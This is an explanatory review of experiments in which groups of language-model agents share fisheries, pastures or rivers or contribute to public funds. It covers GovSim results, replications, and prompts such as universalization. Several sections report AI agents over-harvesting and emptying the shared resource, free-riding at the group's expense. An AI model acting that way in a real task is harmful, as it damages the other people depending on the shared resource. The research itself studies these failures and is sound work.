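# Sustainability and Free-Riding in Groups of Language-Model Agents: Commons and Public Goods Experiments

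## Shared resources, public goods and free-riding

In commons and public goods experiments with language models, several AI agents draw on a shared resource or contribute to a shared fund, and researchers record whether the group sustains it. Each agent is a language model run by a program that repeatedly gives it a text description of its situation, role and memory, then carries out its replies as actions. Economists and political scientists have run such games with people for decades, and researchers using language models have kept most of the rules and vocabulary, along with the theory of what selfish players should do.

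### Taking too much and giving too little

A common-pool resource, or commons, is one that many can draw on, but each unit taken is no longer available to the others. Fish in a lake and grass on an open pasture are the usual examples. A public good benefits all members of a group, whether or not they helped pay for it, and using it does not deplete it. For example, a flood barrier protects every house behind it, and adding another house does not weaken that protection. The danger is that too few people will pay for the barrier to be built.

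A group can spoil a commons by taking too much from it, or a public good by contributing too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates contribution cases from constraint cases, where members help by holding back. A free-rider either enjoys the group's benefit while contributing little or nothing, or takes more than a sustainable share while others hold back. Both situations are social dilemmas, in which each member gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

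### The arithmetic of free-riding

In the standard public goods game each of N players receives an endowment e and decides how much of it, c, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α and divides it equally, non-contributors included. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write a player's payoff as

(e − c) + αC/N, with 1 < α < N,

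where C is the group's total contribution. One token moved from the pocket to the pot costs its owner 1 and brings back α/N, a quantity economists call the marginal per-capita return. Because α is smaller than N, the return is less than 1 and the contributor loses 1 − α/N on every token, whatever the others do. The group as a whole turns that same token into α tokens, which is more than 1. So the group earns most when everyone gives everything, and each player earns most by giving nothing. Universal free-riding is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the state in which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

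Take four players with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, so that the marginal per-capita return is 0.4. One player's earnings are then:

| The player | The other three give everything | The other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| gives 20 | 32 | 8 |
| keeps 20 | 44 | 20 |

A player earns 12 more by keeping the tokens in either column, but if all four players keep them, each ends with 20 instead of 32.

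Experimenters often give a model the rule in a different form. A prompt in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a water-cleaning project for four people with a "50% return rate", which is a marginal per-capita return of 0.5. In its worked example, a player who gives $12 of their $20 earns $18 when the group contributes $20 in total. The prompt doesn't mention that the same player would have earned $24 by keeping the $12, which is the comparison that matters to a selfish player.

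### What repetition changes

Most experiments run for many rounds, so one-round arithmetic is not enough to analyze them. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation for testing language models in which five fishers share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tons, so together they can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or ten each.

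A fisher who cares only about income but looks ahead, and who expects the other four to stay at ten tons, can either take the remaining 60 tons now and leave an empty lake or take ten tons a month. Restraint has yielded more from the seventh month on. If each month leads to another with probability p, restraint yields 10/(1 − p) tons on average, which exceeds 60 when p is above five-sixths. A patient selfish player may therefore preserve the stock without any concern for the neighbours. But if the neighbours mean to empty the lake this month, they will take every fish left behind, and the selfish choice is to grab as well. Repetition makes a sustained lake possible among selfish players but does not guarantee it.

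A known last round removes much of the incentive to conserve. In the final month there is no later harvest to protect, so each fisher asks for as much as the rules allow and the five split what is there. A ton left in the lake one month earlier would grow to two tons, but the fisher who left it can expect only one-fifth of that, or 0.4 tons, which is less than the ton they could have taken at once. A sole owner would wait, because they would collect both tons. The five fishers instead empty the lake a month early, and the same comparison then applies to each earlier month, back to the first. Leaving fish in the lake is a contribution to a public good, and the 0.4, which is the stock's growth factor divided by the number of fishers, plays the same role as α/N in the public goods game.

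Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contains a short formal proof for a game in which a donor can give up some of its own payoff to help another player. In the last round, helping only lowers the donor's payoff, so the donor refuses. The choice in the round before cannot change that refusal, so the donor refuses there too, and the same argument applies to each earlier round back to the first.

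The argument applies only when players know which round is last, and experimenters do not always tell them. GovSim runs stop after twelve months, but the prompt mentions only income "over many months". In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), pairs of models played 15 rounds with no information about the game's length and cooperated in roughly nine rounds out of ten. The paper's first version compared this result with the prediction for a known last round, but the second version withdrew the comparison because conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium when the end is unknown.

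Models differ widely in whether they reason backwards when they know which round is the last. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma in which two players each cooperate or defect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with 10 to 20% typically for people, and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. A 32-billion-parameter model in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) fell in between. It contributed more when the game had an uncertain end, but an announced last round made it cut its contribution at only one of the temperatures tested (temperature sets how randomly a model picks its words).

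The effect of an expected future also depends on the type of dilemma. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) showed 21 small open models identical records of past play and asked for one decision. The models were told either that the round was the last, or that there was a 99% chance of another round, the others would see the choice, and the goal was long-run points. In the commons game, the models showed restraint 44% of the time under the first instruction and 59% under the second. In the public goods game, the contribution rates were 74% and 73%. High total extraction in the commons game lowers earnings per unit, but no stock carries over between rounds, so the 15-point difference is a response to the stated future rather than to depletion of the resource. The 74% contribution rate in a final round is far from what backward induction implies, since each contribution is a certain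 loss to the contributor.

### Hardin's ruin and Ostrom's survivors

The pessimistic view of the commons goes back to the ecologist Garrett Hardin. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all, where a herdsman considers adding one more animal. He would keep all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but share the damage from overgrazing with the other herdsmen, so he would bear only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does everyone else: "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Hardin saw pollution as the same problem in reverse, since a factory's share of the harm from its waste is smaller than the cost of treating the waste. His remedies were private property where someone can fence the resource, and otherwise "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and enforceable laws.

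The arithmetic is sound for herdsmen who decide separately and have no rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom used field evidence to examine whether real herdsmen live like that. She compared communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain, the Philippines and elsewhere. Some villages had maintained pastures and irrigation systems for generations under rules they made themselves, while other cases had failed. Zhou and Ianchenko (2026), in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, recount that these findings led Hardin to narrow his claim in 1998 to the "unmanaged commons". Hardin uses the same qualifier in his later encyclopedia article, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*.

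Ostrom found no single set of rules behind the successes, and instead named eight features that the lasting institutions tended to share. The glosses here condense those of Zhou and Ianchenko and of the table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*:

1. **Clear boundaries:** everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. **Fit with local conditions:** what a user may take suits the state of the resource and the labour or money that user puts in.
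3. **Collective choice:** most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. **Monitoring:** the users, or people answerable to them, check the resource and what others take.
5. **Graduated sanctions:** the penalty grows with the seriousness of the offence.
6. **Conflict resolution:** users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. **Right to organise:** outside authorities do not challenge the users' own institutions.
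8. **Nested enterprises:** where a resource is part of a larger system, its governance has several layers.

According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, such institutions are usually absent where a commons has failed. This is a correlation across case studies, so it doesn't show which feature, if any, prevents failure. Experiments can vary one feature at a time. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) reports that human players' contributions to a public good usually decline over repeated rounds, and that the chance to punish free-riders tends to raise them. The language-model experiments add or remove some of the same features, such as communication, sanctions and votes on rules.

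### How researchers run a group of language models

A group usually consists of one model used several times over. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues send the same model five separate series of prompts, addressed to five fishers called John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. A month on the lake goes like this:

1. Each agent receives the rules, the date, a short list of its own dated memories and the question of how many tons, from 0 to 100, it would catch. The prompt asks it to think step by step and to end with a number.
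2. The program collects all five numbers before it removes any fish, so no agent can see another's choice or gain by going first. If the requests exceed the stock, the program hands out the fish unit by unit at random.
3. A moderator announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat.
4. Each agent writes down what it wants to remember, and the program puts these notes into later prompts.

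The model itself does not change between rounds. An agent carries forward only text, so the designer decides what it can know about the past. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) used a public goods game of 20 rounds and added the results of each round to the models' context. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed their agents only the last five rounds. They also did not let the agents communicate, and they shuffled the agents' labels every round so that no agent could build a reputation under a name.

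The prompts also differ in the goals they set. GovSim tells each fisher to optimise long-run income, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left out any goal. A greedy harvest in GovSim is therefore partly a result of following the instruction, possibly combined with poor arithmetic. Greedy play without a stated goal is closer to a default tendency of the model, although the rules of a well-known economics game may also influence how it plays.

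Human groups mix people who give everything with people who give nothing, and Perc and colleagues trace the usual decline in contributions to the way those who give nothing discourage those who give everything. Five copies of one model start with far less variety, so a single habit, such as asking for 20 tons in the first month, can appear in all five at once and empty the lake.

### Why a handful of runs leaves wide uncertainty

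A run is one complete play of a simulation. Agents in the same run react to each other, so five fishers over twelve months give one observation of whether a lake survives, not five or sixty. Piatti and colleagues repeated each simulation with five random seeds (a seed is the starting number for a program's random draws). They also set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable next word. Some randomness remained because the software and the companies' servers do not compute exactly the same way each time.

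With five runs, an observed survival rate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Claude 3 Opus kept the GovSim lake from collapsing in three of five runs. The 95% Wilson interval for that result, a standard estimate of the range of true rates compatible with a count, is 23% to 88%. Even five survivals in five runs would be compatible with a true survival rate as low as 57%, and five collapses with a rate as high as 43%. Affonso uses the same formula with between 56 and 616 cooperation trials per model, and at 616 trials the uncertainty is about four percentage points either way.

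Averages are similarly imprecise when some runs collapse at once and others last to the end. Over fifteen runs in three settings, Claude 3 Opus preserved the resource for 6.9 months on average, with a 95% interval of 2.9 months on either side. With this much noise, only large differences between models are detectable. Halving an interval takes about four times as many runs, which was expensive in 2024, when Piatti and colleagues put the cost of one full simulation at about $20 with Claude 3 Opus and $30 with GPT-4. More runs of the same prompt would also measure only the chance variation under that prompt, so researchers have to vary the wording to find out how much the result depends on it.

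## The GovSim fishery, pasture and river: why most groups collapsed

Much of the later research on language models and shared resources uses GovSim or a modified version of it. The simulation lasts twelve months. Each month, five agents harvest privately, learn who took what, and then talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to a cap of 100 units. If the stock falls below 5 units, it collapses and nobody can take anything more. Because the agents talk only after harvesting, they make their first choice without having heard from one another.

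Piatti and colleagues also wrote pasture and river versions of the game. In the pasture, the agents are shepherds who decide how many flocks to send to 100 hectares of common grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the river version, the agents own factories, and each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1% of the water. The uneaten grass and the clean water double every month as the fish do, so only the story differs between settings, and the same five numbers have the same effect in each.

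### Ten, twelve or twenty tons each

The sustainability threshold is the largest total harvest that leaves the stock able to regrow to its present size. Piatti and colleagues define it as

f(t) = max{x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)},

where h(t) is the stock in month t, x is the total harvest and g is the growth factor, which is 2. The threshold is therefore half the stock: 50 tons when the lake holds 100, and 40 when it holds 80. An equal share of it for each of the five fishers is a tenth of the stock.

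The table shows what happens to the lake when all five fishers ask for the same amount every month. Efficiency is the group's total harvest as a share of 600 tons, the amount the group would catch by harvesting at the threshold for twelve months.

| Each fisher asks for | Stock in month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total harvest in the year | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 | 100% |
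| 12 tons | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 160 | 26.7% |
| 20 tons | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 16.7% |

Ten tons each is safe only when the lake is full. If the fishers take 12 each in the first month and then go back to ten, the stock still falls from 100 tons to 80, 60, 20 and then 0, because a constant harvest of 50 tons doubles the shortfall every month. A group that notices the drop to 80 can easily fix it by taking six tons each for a month, which leaves 50 in the lake and brings the stock back to 100 the next month. The agents therefore have to work out the limit from the current stock instead of relying on a remembered quota.

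### Scoring a run

Survival time is the number of months the stock stays above 5, and the survival rate is the share of runs that reach month twelve. Gain is one agent's total harvest, so an agent that takes ten units every month for twelve months gains 120. Equality is 100% minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount.

Piatti and colleagues also report over-usage, the share of harvest decisions that exceed the threshold, but their figures are hard to interpret. Their formula compares a single agent's harvest with the limit for the whole group, which is 50 tons when the lake is full. The figure for Claude 3 Haiku is also inconsistent with the number of decisions. Its runs all ended after one month, in which five agents make five decisions, so the share in each run has to be a multiple of 20%. The reported figure is 35.7% in every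 setting, with no variation between runs. Survival time and gain do not have these problems, and most of what follows relies on them.

### The 2024 results

The first tests covered sixteen models, all of them now old, with five runs per model in each setting. Five models kept a resource going for the full year at least once:

| Model | Lake: runs that survived | Pasture | River | Survival rate, all 15 runs | Mean survival time (months) | Efficiency |
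|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% | 9.3 | 55.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% | 6.9 | 48.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% | 6.6 | 52.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% | 4.5 | 30.3% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 26.2% |

With the other eleven models, the resource never lasted until month twelve, and it lasted less than two months on average. Seven of them, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used up the stock in the first month of every run. Across all models and settings, the resource lasted the year in 25 of 240 runs.

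GPT-4o had the best survival rate, but eight survivals in fifteen runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 75%, so its lead over Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-turbo could be chance. In the fishery, each GPT-4o agent caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons over the year, or about six a month, while GPT-4-turbo agents caught 109. An example in the fishery prompt, in which five fishers catch 30 tons between them, also works out to six each and may have acted as an anchor. GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3% when the researchers added a greedy newcomer.

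The lake was easier than the other two settings, with 16 survivals in 80 runs against five on the pasture and four on the river. GPT-4-turbo kept the lake going in all five runs and lost the pasture in the second month in all five, a difference too large to put down to chance. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is simpler because it has one quantity to track, whereas a shepherd has to relate sheep to grass and a factory owner has to relate widgets to clean water. That may be part of the explanation, but it does not account for the results of Claude 3 Opus. The pasture and the river both have two quantities, yet Claude 3 Opus preserved the pasture in four of five runs and used up the river in the first month every time.

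### Replications and newer models

Three teams have repeated the experiment. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran eight of the original models on the lake, three times each. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again lasted twelve months in every run, and the other six models again collapsed within two. The over-usage figures did not match the original ones, with Llama-3-70B scoring 100% compared with 39% in the original. Among the models new to the game, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 lasted the year and caught 119.4 of the possible 120 tons per agent, while GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models collapsed almost at once. The results were much the same with Japanese prompts.

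The original study concluded that only the largest and most powerful models could sustain a resource. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced the advantage of larger models, but also tested models trained for step-by-step reasoning: Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. These did better than general-purpose models of similar size but used more computation. Size was a fair predictor of success among the models of early 2024, but Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, then found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, another small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, sustained the resource. It has 14 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Llama-3-70B, which failed in every run of the original study.

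Nobody appears to have published a run of the plain game with a leading model from late 2026. The most recent runs with discussion seem to be in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies how relationships among agents affect a group. It used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, models from 2024 and 2025. Other recent work changes the rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), for example, the agents write laws for their fishery.

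*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in all three settings, but without the discussion between agents. It ran 50 games per setting, ten times as many as in the original results. With an ordinary prompt that asks each agent to reason about the situation and then act, groups lasted an average of 5.6 months at the lake, 2.6 on the pasture and 1.4 on the river. The order of difficulty was the same as in the original results. Groups of models newer than those of 2024 therefore still collapse, at least when the agents cannot talk.

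GPT-5 has played a related game with different payoffs. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four agents a pool of $120 that doubles each round up to its starting size. When all four had equal powers, GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B each preserved the pool for twelve rounds in all five runs, and o4-mini did so in two. An agent gives up less by holding back in this game than in GovSim, because whatever stays in the pool also pays every agent a return in the same round. An agent that takes another $3 gains 1 and loses 0.75, whereas a GovSim fisher who takes an extra ton loses nothing until the next month. GPT-5's success is weak evidence about how it would do in GovSim, since GPT-4o-mini also preserved the pool in every equal-powers run but emptied the GovSim lake in the first month.

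### Four tests of understanding

To find out why some models did better than others, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four sets of 150 short problems outside the game. Each problem repeated the rules and stated a current stock of 10 to 100 units. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in survival time across models that a straight-line fit on their test scores accounts for.

| Test | What the model had to answer | R² |
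|---|---|---|
| Simulation dynamics | If everyone takes M units, how much will there be next month? | 0.69 |
| Sustainable action | How much would you take this month? | 0.92 |
| Threshold, equal harvests stated | If everyone takes the same amount, what is the most each can take without shrinking the stock? | 0.76 |
| Threshold, equal harvests not stated | What is the most each can take without shrinking the stock? | 0.82 |

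For example, if the lake holds 60 tons and each of the five fishers catches eight, the right forecast is 2 × (60 − 40) = 40 tons. The most each fisher can sustainably take from a stock of 60 tons is six.

Models with higher scores kept their resources for longer. Piatti and colleagues conclude that most groups probably collapsed because the models could not work out how greedy harvests would affect the group over time. If so, better reasoning should prevent collapse. The alternative explanation is motive, where a model foresees the damage and overharvests anyway.

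The sustainable-action problem has the highest correlation but is the least useful for telling miscalculation from greed. When the stock is 100, it is the same question that the agents answer in the first month of the game, so a model that gives a large number in the test will give a large number in the game for either reason. The threshold question without stated equal harvests has a different weakness. The limit for one fisher depends on what the other four catch, and the answer key assumes an equal split. A model passes if it makes the same assumption, although Piatti and colleagues treat the question as a test of forming beliefs about the other agents.

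Forecasting the stock and calculating the threshold for equal harvests are purer tests of foresight, but models that did well on them did not always show restraint. In the pasture setting, Llama-3-70B got 76% of the forecasts and 97% of the thresholds right. But when asked how many flocks it would send, it chose a sustainable number 0% of the time, and in the game its groups used up all the grass in the first month of every run. Claude 3 Opus calculated the river's threshold correctly in every problem, but its groups also failed in the first month of all five runs. It got only 11% of the river forecasts right, though that score may be misleading because the question is about how polluted the water will be, while the answer key gives the clean share. Both models could find the limit when asked for it, but when asked how much to take, they either did not look for the limit or did not keep to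 it.

Correlations across the sixteen models can't show which of these possibilities is right, because the models differ in size, training data and fine-tuning. A company that trains a model to be better at arithmetic may also have trained it more thoroughly to be considerate. Test scores would then rise with survival time even if arithmetic had no effect on the harvests.

### Foresight, motive and the expected behaviour of others

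Several other results suggest that groups collapsed through poor foresight rather than plain greed. The prompts ask for long-run income, and a fisher in a group that empties the lake at once gets about 20 tons instead of the 120 available over the year, which is a poor result even for a selfish agent. Greed also does not obviously explain why GPT-4-turbo held back with fish but not with grass, when the payoffs are the same. Van Erven and colleagues found that training to reason at length improved survival. Stating the threshold in the prompt also improved it. None of this is conclusive. Training texts often warn about overfishing, so the word "fish" may prompt restraint without any calculation. Reasoning-trained models also differ from their counterparts in more than their ability to plan.

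Groups whose players look ahead can also collapse early. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) tested five simple learning programs on the GovSim lake, with no language model involved. Each program kept a table of the long-run catch it could expect from each choice at each stock level, and corrected the table over a million steps of play. When each program was rewarded for its own catch, the programs ended up asking for about 48 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. Changing only the reward, to the group's average catch, kept the lake alive for all twelve months, although the programs caught only two tons each.

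The learners had a good reason to take large catches, however. During training, each chose its catch at random half the time, so a fish left in the lake was unlikely to be there a month later. A language-model agent that expects the other four to overfish has the same reason to take more now. Its harvest would look greedy or short-sighted, but the cause would be its pessimistic guess about the others.

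Yuan and colleagues argue that something like this happens when they ask their agents to predict one another, because agents that expect others to harvest have a reason to harvest first. Their results support this only in part, since the effect of thinking about the others depended on the prompt. Agents that tried to infer the intentions behind the others' actions did worse than agents with the ordinary prompt in all three settings, and at the lake they lasted 3.5 months instead of 5.6. But agents that formed and tested hypotheses about the others' strategies did better in all three, and lasted 9.7 months at the lake.

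Some collapses look more like a mistake about how much there is to share. In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, every GPT-4o-mini agent caught 20 tons in the first month, a fifth of the whole lake. The agents had divided the stock equally when they should have divided the regrowth. Yuan and colleagues report the same error. Their prompt tells each agent to work out whether the resource is contested and how the group should divide it. With this prompt, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lasted 11.9 months at the lake, 8.6 on the pasture and 10.1 on the river. When they removed the step that identifies the resource as contested, the agents shared out its full capacity, and average survival fell from 85% of the twelve months to 58%. The model and payoffs stayed the same and the agents could never communicate, so the ordinary agents' collapses cannot have come from a fixed inability to conserve or a fixed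 preference for taking too much.

Equal division of the stock does not explain every collapse either. Llama-3-8B also emptied the lake in the first month of every original run, but its agents' catches were very unequal. Weak models may also tend to name large numbers whatever the task. Curvo and colleagues built a reversed version of the game in which housemates must take out trash before it fills the house, and five of the eight models that had emptied the lake kept the house habitable for the full year in every run. They attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. A simpler explanation is the habit of naming large numbers, which would ruin the lake but keep the house clean even if the model understood neither game.

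## Asking "what if everyone did that?"

GovSim groups may have collapsed because no agent considered what would happen to the stock if all five harvested as much as it did. If so, a prompt that raises the point should help. Piatti and colleagues tried one based on universalization, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. They added one sentence to each agent's memory, and the resource lasted about four months longer on average. But the sentence also stated how much the agents could safely take, so the improvement may have little to do with moral reasoning.

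### How universalizing differs from forecasting

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant applies the test to the principle behind an act. He argues that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. One of his examples is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to. If everyone in need of money did this, nobody would believe such promises and the trick would stop working. The borrower therefore cannot consistently want everyone to do it, however little harm this one lie does.

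In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied how ordinary people use this idea to judge acts that are harmless when one person does them but harmful when many do. People's judgments of one person's act depended on what would happen if everyone who wanted to do the same did so. Unlike Kant's test, this one is about consequences, though those of an imagined case.

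A forecast, by contrast, starts from what the others are likely to do. Suppose the lake holds 100 tons and a fisher expects the other four to catch eight tons each. The forecast shows no damage if the fisher takes 18 tons, because 50 tons remain and the stock recovers fully. But 18 tons fails the universalization test, because if all five took that much, only ten tons would remain and the lake would hold 20 tons the next month.

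The two methods also give different answers when a fisher expects the others to empty the lake. A fisher who relies on a forecast then has a reason to take as much as possible. One who universalizes would still take ten tons, because the method ignores what the others are likely to do. A group of universalizers would therefore avoid collapses that start with pessimistic guesses about the neighbours, but a lone universalizer among greedy fishers would catch little and fail to prevent the collapse.

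### One sentence in the agents' memory

The added sentence tells each agent that the stock will be smaller next month "if everyone takes more than f(t)". The program calculates f(t), the sustainability threshold, from the current stock. Piatti and colleagues expected the sentence to correct agents that reason "I should take as many fish as I can", since five agents with that policy would empty the lake immediately.

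They tested it in all three GovSim settings, leaving out Claude 3 Opus because of the cost. Average survival time rose by 4 months, each agent's total gain by 29 units and efficiency by 24 percentage points, all with p < 0.001. The gain and efficiency figures are the same result, because efficiency here is the average agent's gain divided by 120. The averages omit two combinations of model and setting in which the resource had already lasted the full year. According to the survival rates in the appendix, which cover 14 models, the resource lasted the year in 78 of 210 runs with the sentence and 17 of 210 without it.

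The averages combine very different results. The table gives mean survival time in months, first without the sentence and then with it. The figures for GPT-4-turbo come from rows labeled "GPT-4" in the appendix. That label is probably a mistake, because the improvements in those rows match GPT-4-turbo's earlier results, not GPT-4's.

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |
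| GPT-4-turbo | 12 → 12 | 2 → 10.4 | 5.8 → 12 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12 | 3.2 → 12 | 3.6 → 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 → 12 | 1 → 10.4 | 1 → 2.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 12 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

Curvo and colleagues repeated the test on the lake, with three runs per model. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Llama-3 models emptied the lake within two months without the sentence, but lasted all twelve months in every run with it. Survival time rose from 1 month to 6.7 for Mistral-7B and from 1 to 7.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, while two small Llama-2 models still collapsed in the first month. The size of the effect for a given model remains uncertain, since Llama-3-8B survived in all three of these runs but in only one of five in the original study.

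GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 sustained the lake with or without the sentence. Curvo and colleagues conclude that large models do not need the principle and small ones fail without it. Their conclusion holds for the lake, but on the pasture the sentence raised the number of runs GPT-4o survived from one of five to all five.

### Ten tons or fifty

The formula for f(t) gives the limit for the whole group, which is 50 tons when the lake is full. Read literally, the sentence would then mean that the lake will shrink if everyone takes more than 50 tons. That is true, but the lake also shrinks if everyone takes 11 tons, and the sentence would give an agent planning to catch 20 tons no reason to take less.

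The appendix points to the share per agent instead. The river version of the sentence mentions factory owners who each produce "more than 10 widgets". The pasture version leaves the number of flocks as a variable, F, but adds "consuming 10 hectares of grass". Since a flock eats one hectare, F must also be 10. But the captions define F as f(t), so the paper is inconsistent.

The results also fit the number ten much better than fifty. With the sentence, Claude 3 Haiku agents caught 109 tons each over the year, or about nine a month. In the replication, GPT-4o-mini agents caught 20 tons each in the first month without the sentence. With it, they caught exactly 120 tons each over twelve months, or ten a month, in every run. A model that had failed to find the limit seems unlikely to have arrived at ten tons a month after reading the number 50.

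### Separating the number from the question

Each agent therefore received the answer to the calculation that the weaker models were failing to make. The program also updated the answer every month, so the agents no longer had to notice when a falling stock made ten tons too much. The sentence contains no question and nothing about what anyone ought to do, so an agent could treat the number as a quota without imagining everyone else doing the same.

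Three variations of the prompt would help to separate the two explanations:

| What the agent reads | Expected result if the number matters | Expected result if universalizing matters |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone: the limit this month is ten tons each | As much improvement as with the full sentence | Little improvement |
| The question alone: what would happen if everyone caught as much as you plan to? | Little improvement | Longer survival |
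| The full sentence with a wrong number, such as 15 tons | Agents take 15 tons each and the lake is empty in the second month | Agents notice that 75 tons is too much and take less |

Failure with the question alone would be hard to interpret, however, because a model could genuinely try to answer it, get the sum wrong and overharvest. Giving agents a wrong number is a clearer test, because an agent that simply follows it will behave differently from one that checks it against the rules.

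Silverio and colleagues compared numerical and ethical prompts on recent small open models. They confirmed that the original sentence improves performance, but attributed most of the gain to the numerical instruction rather than the principle. When they tried other frameworks for social reasoning, prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones.

van Erven and colleagues varied how abstractly the prompt expressed universalization. They also tried the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's device of choosing rules without knowing which position in society one will occupy. Older models benefited a great deal from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied. This is what one would expect if the number replaces a calculation that newer models can do for themselves. The success of Yuan and colleagues' prompt, which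 left a newer model to work out the division itself, fits the same explanation.

GPT-4o's harvests are further evidence that the number in the sentence matters. At the lake, the sentence raised its agents' average catch from about six tons a month to almost ten. Curvo and colleagues found the same change, from 71 tons per agent over the year to 116. An appeal to restraint would not normally lead cautious agents to catch more fish, but they can learn from a stated limit that they have room to do so. This result alone is not conclusive, because full universalization could have the same effect if the agents worked out that everyone could safely take ten.

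The correct number was not always enough to preserve the resource. With the sentence, Llama-3-70B preserved the lake and the river in every run but used up the pasture in the first month every time. The pasture sentence is the most awkward of the three, and a reader could take its ten hectares to be the group's total consumption. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-110B and GPT-4o preserved the pasture in all their runs with the same sentence.

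### Patience without a stated limit

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, tried to make agents more far-sighted without telling them the limit. They used a psychological questionnaire with twelve statements about how much a person thinks about the future, five describing a long-term outlook and seven a short-term one. They rewrote the statements as traits of the agent and put one set or the other into its prompt. The long-term prompt, for example, describes the agent as "willing to sacrifice [its] immediate happiness or well-being" for future outcomes. Every agent's prompt also includes the goal of earning as much as possible.

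The first test was an apple-picking game for two agents, with 20 runs per condition. The game has two patches, each with room for five apples. At every step, an agent can pick an apple, wait or move to the other patch. Each patch may then regrow one apple, with a probability equal to the fraction of its five spaces that still hold apples. A patch with three apples has a 60% chance of regrowth, and an empty patch never regrows. The game ends after 50 steps, or sooner if both patches are empty.

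Agents with only the earning goal stripped the patches early, and those with the short-term traits were even greedier. Agents with the long-term traits waited or changed patches when apples ran low, which delayed depletion and increased the total reward. This happened with both Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B.

Part of the benefit depended on practical instructions in every agent's prompt about valid moves, remembering past events and avoiding uncoordinated actions that could do irreversible damage. For the long-term agents, these instructions raised the joint reward by 30.75 with Llama and 43.75 with Qwen, or about six and nine apples. For agents with only the earning goal, they raised it by 8 with Llama and lowered it by 1 with Qwen. The instructions seem to have worked better with the traits than without them.

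The researchers also changed the models' behaviour without adding any traits to the prompt, by a technique called activation steering. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, layer by layer. They recorded these numbers while the model read long-term and short-term statements, and extracted the main direction of difference, c. When the model later made a decision, they shifted its internal state e to

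e + αc,

where α sets the strength and direction of the push.

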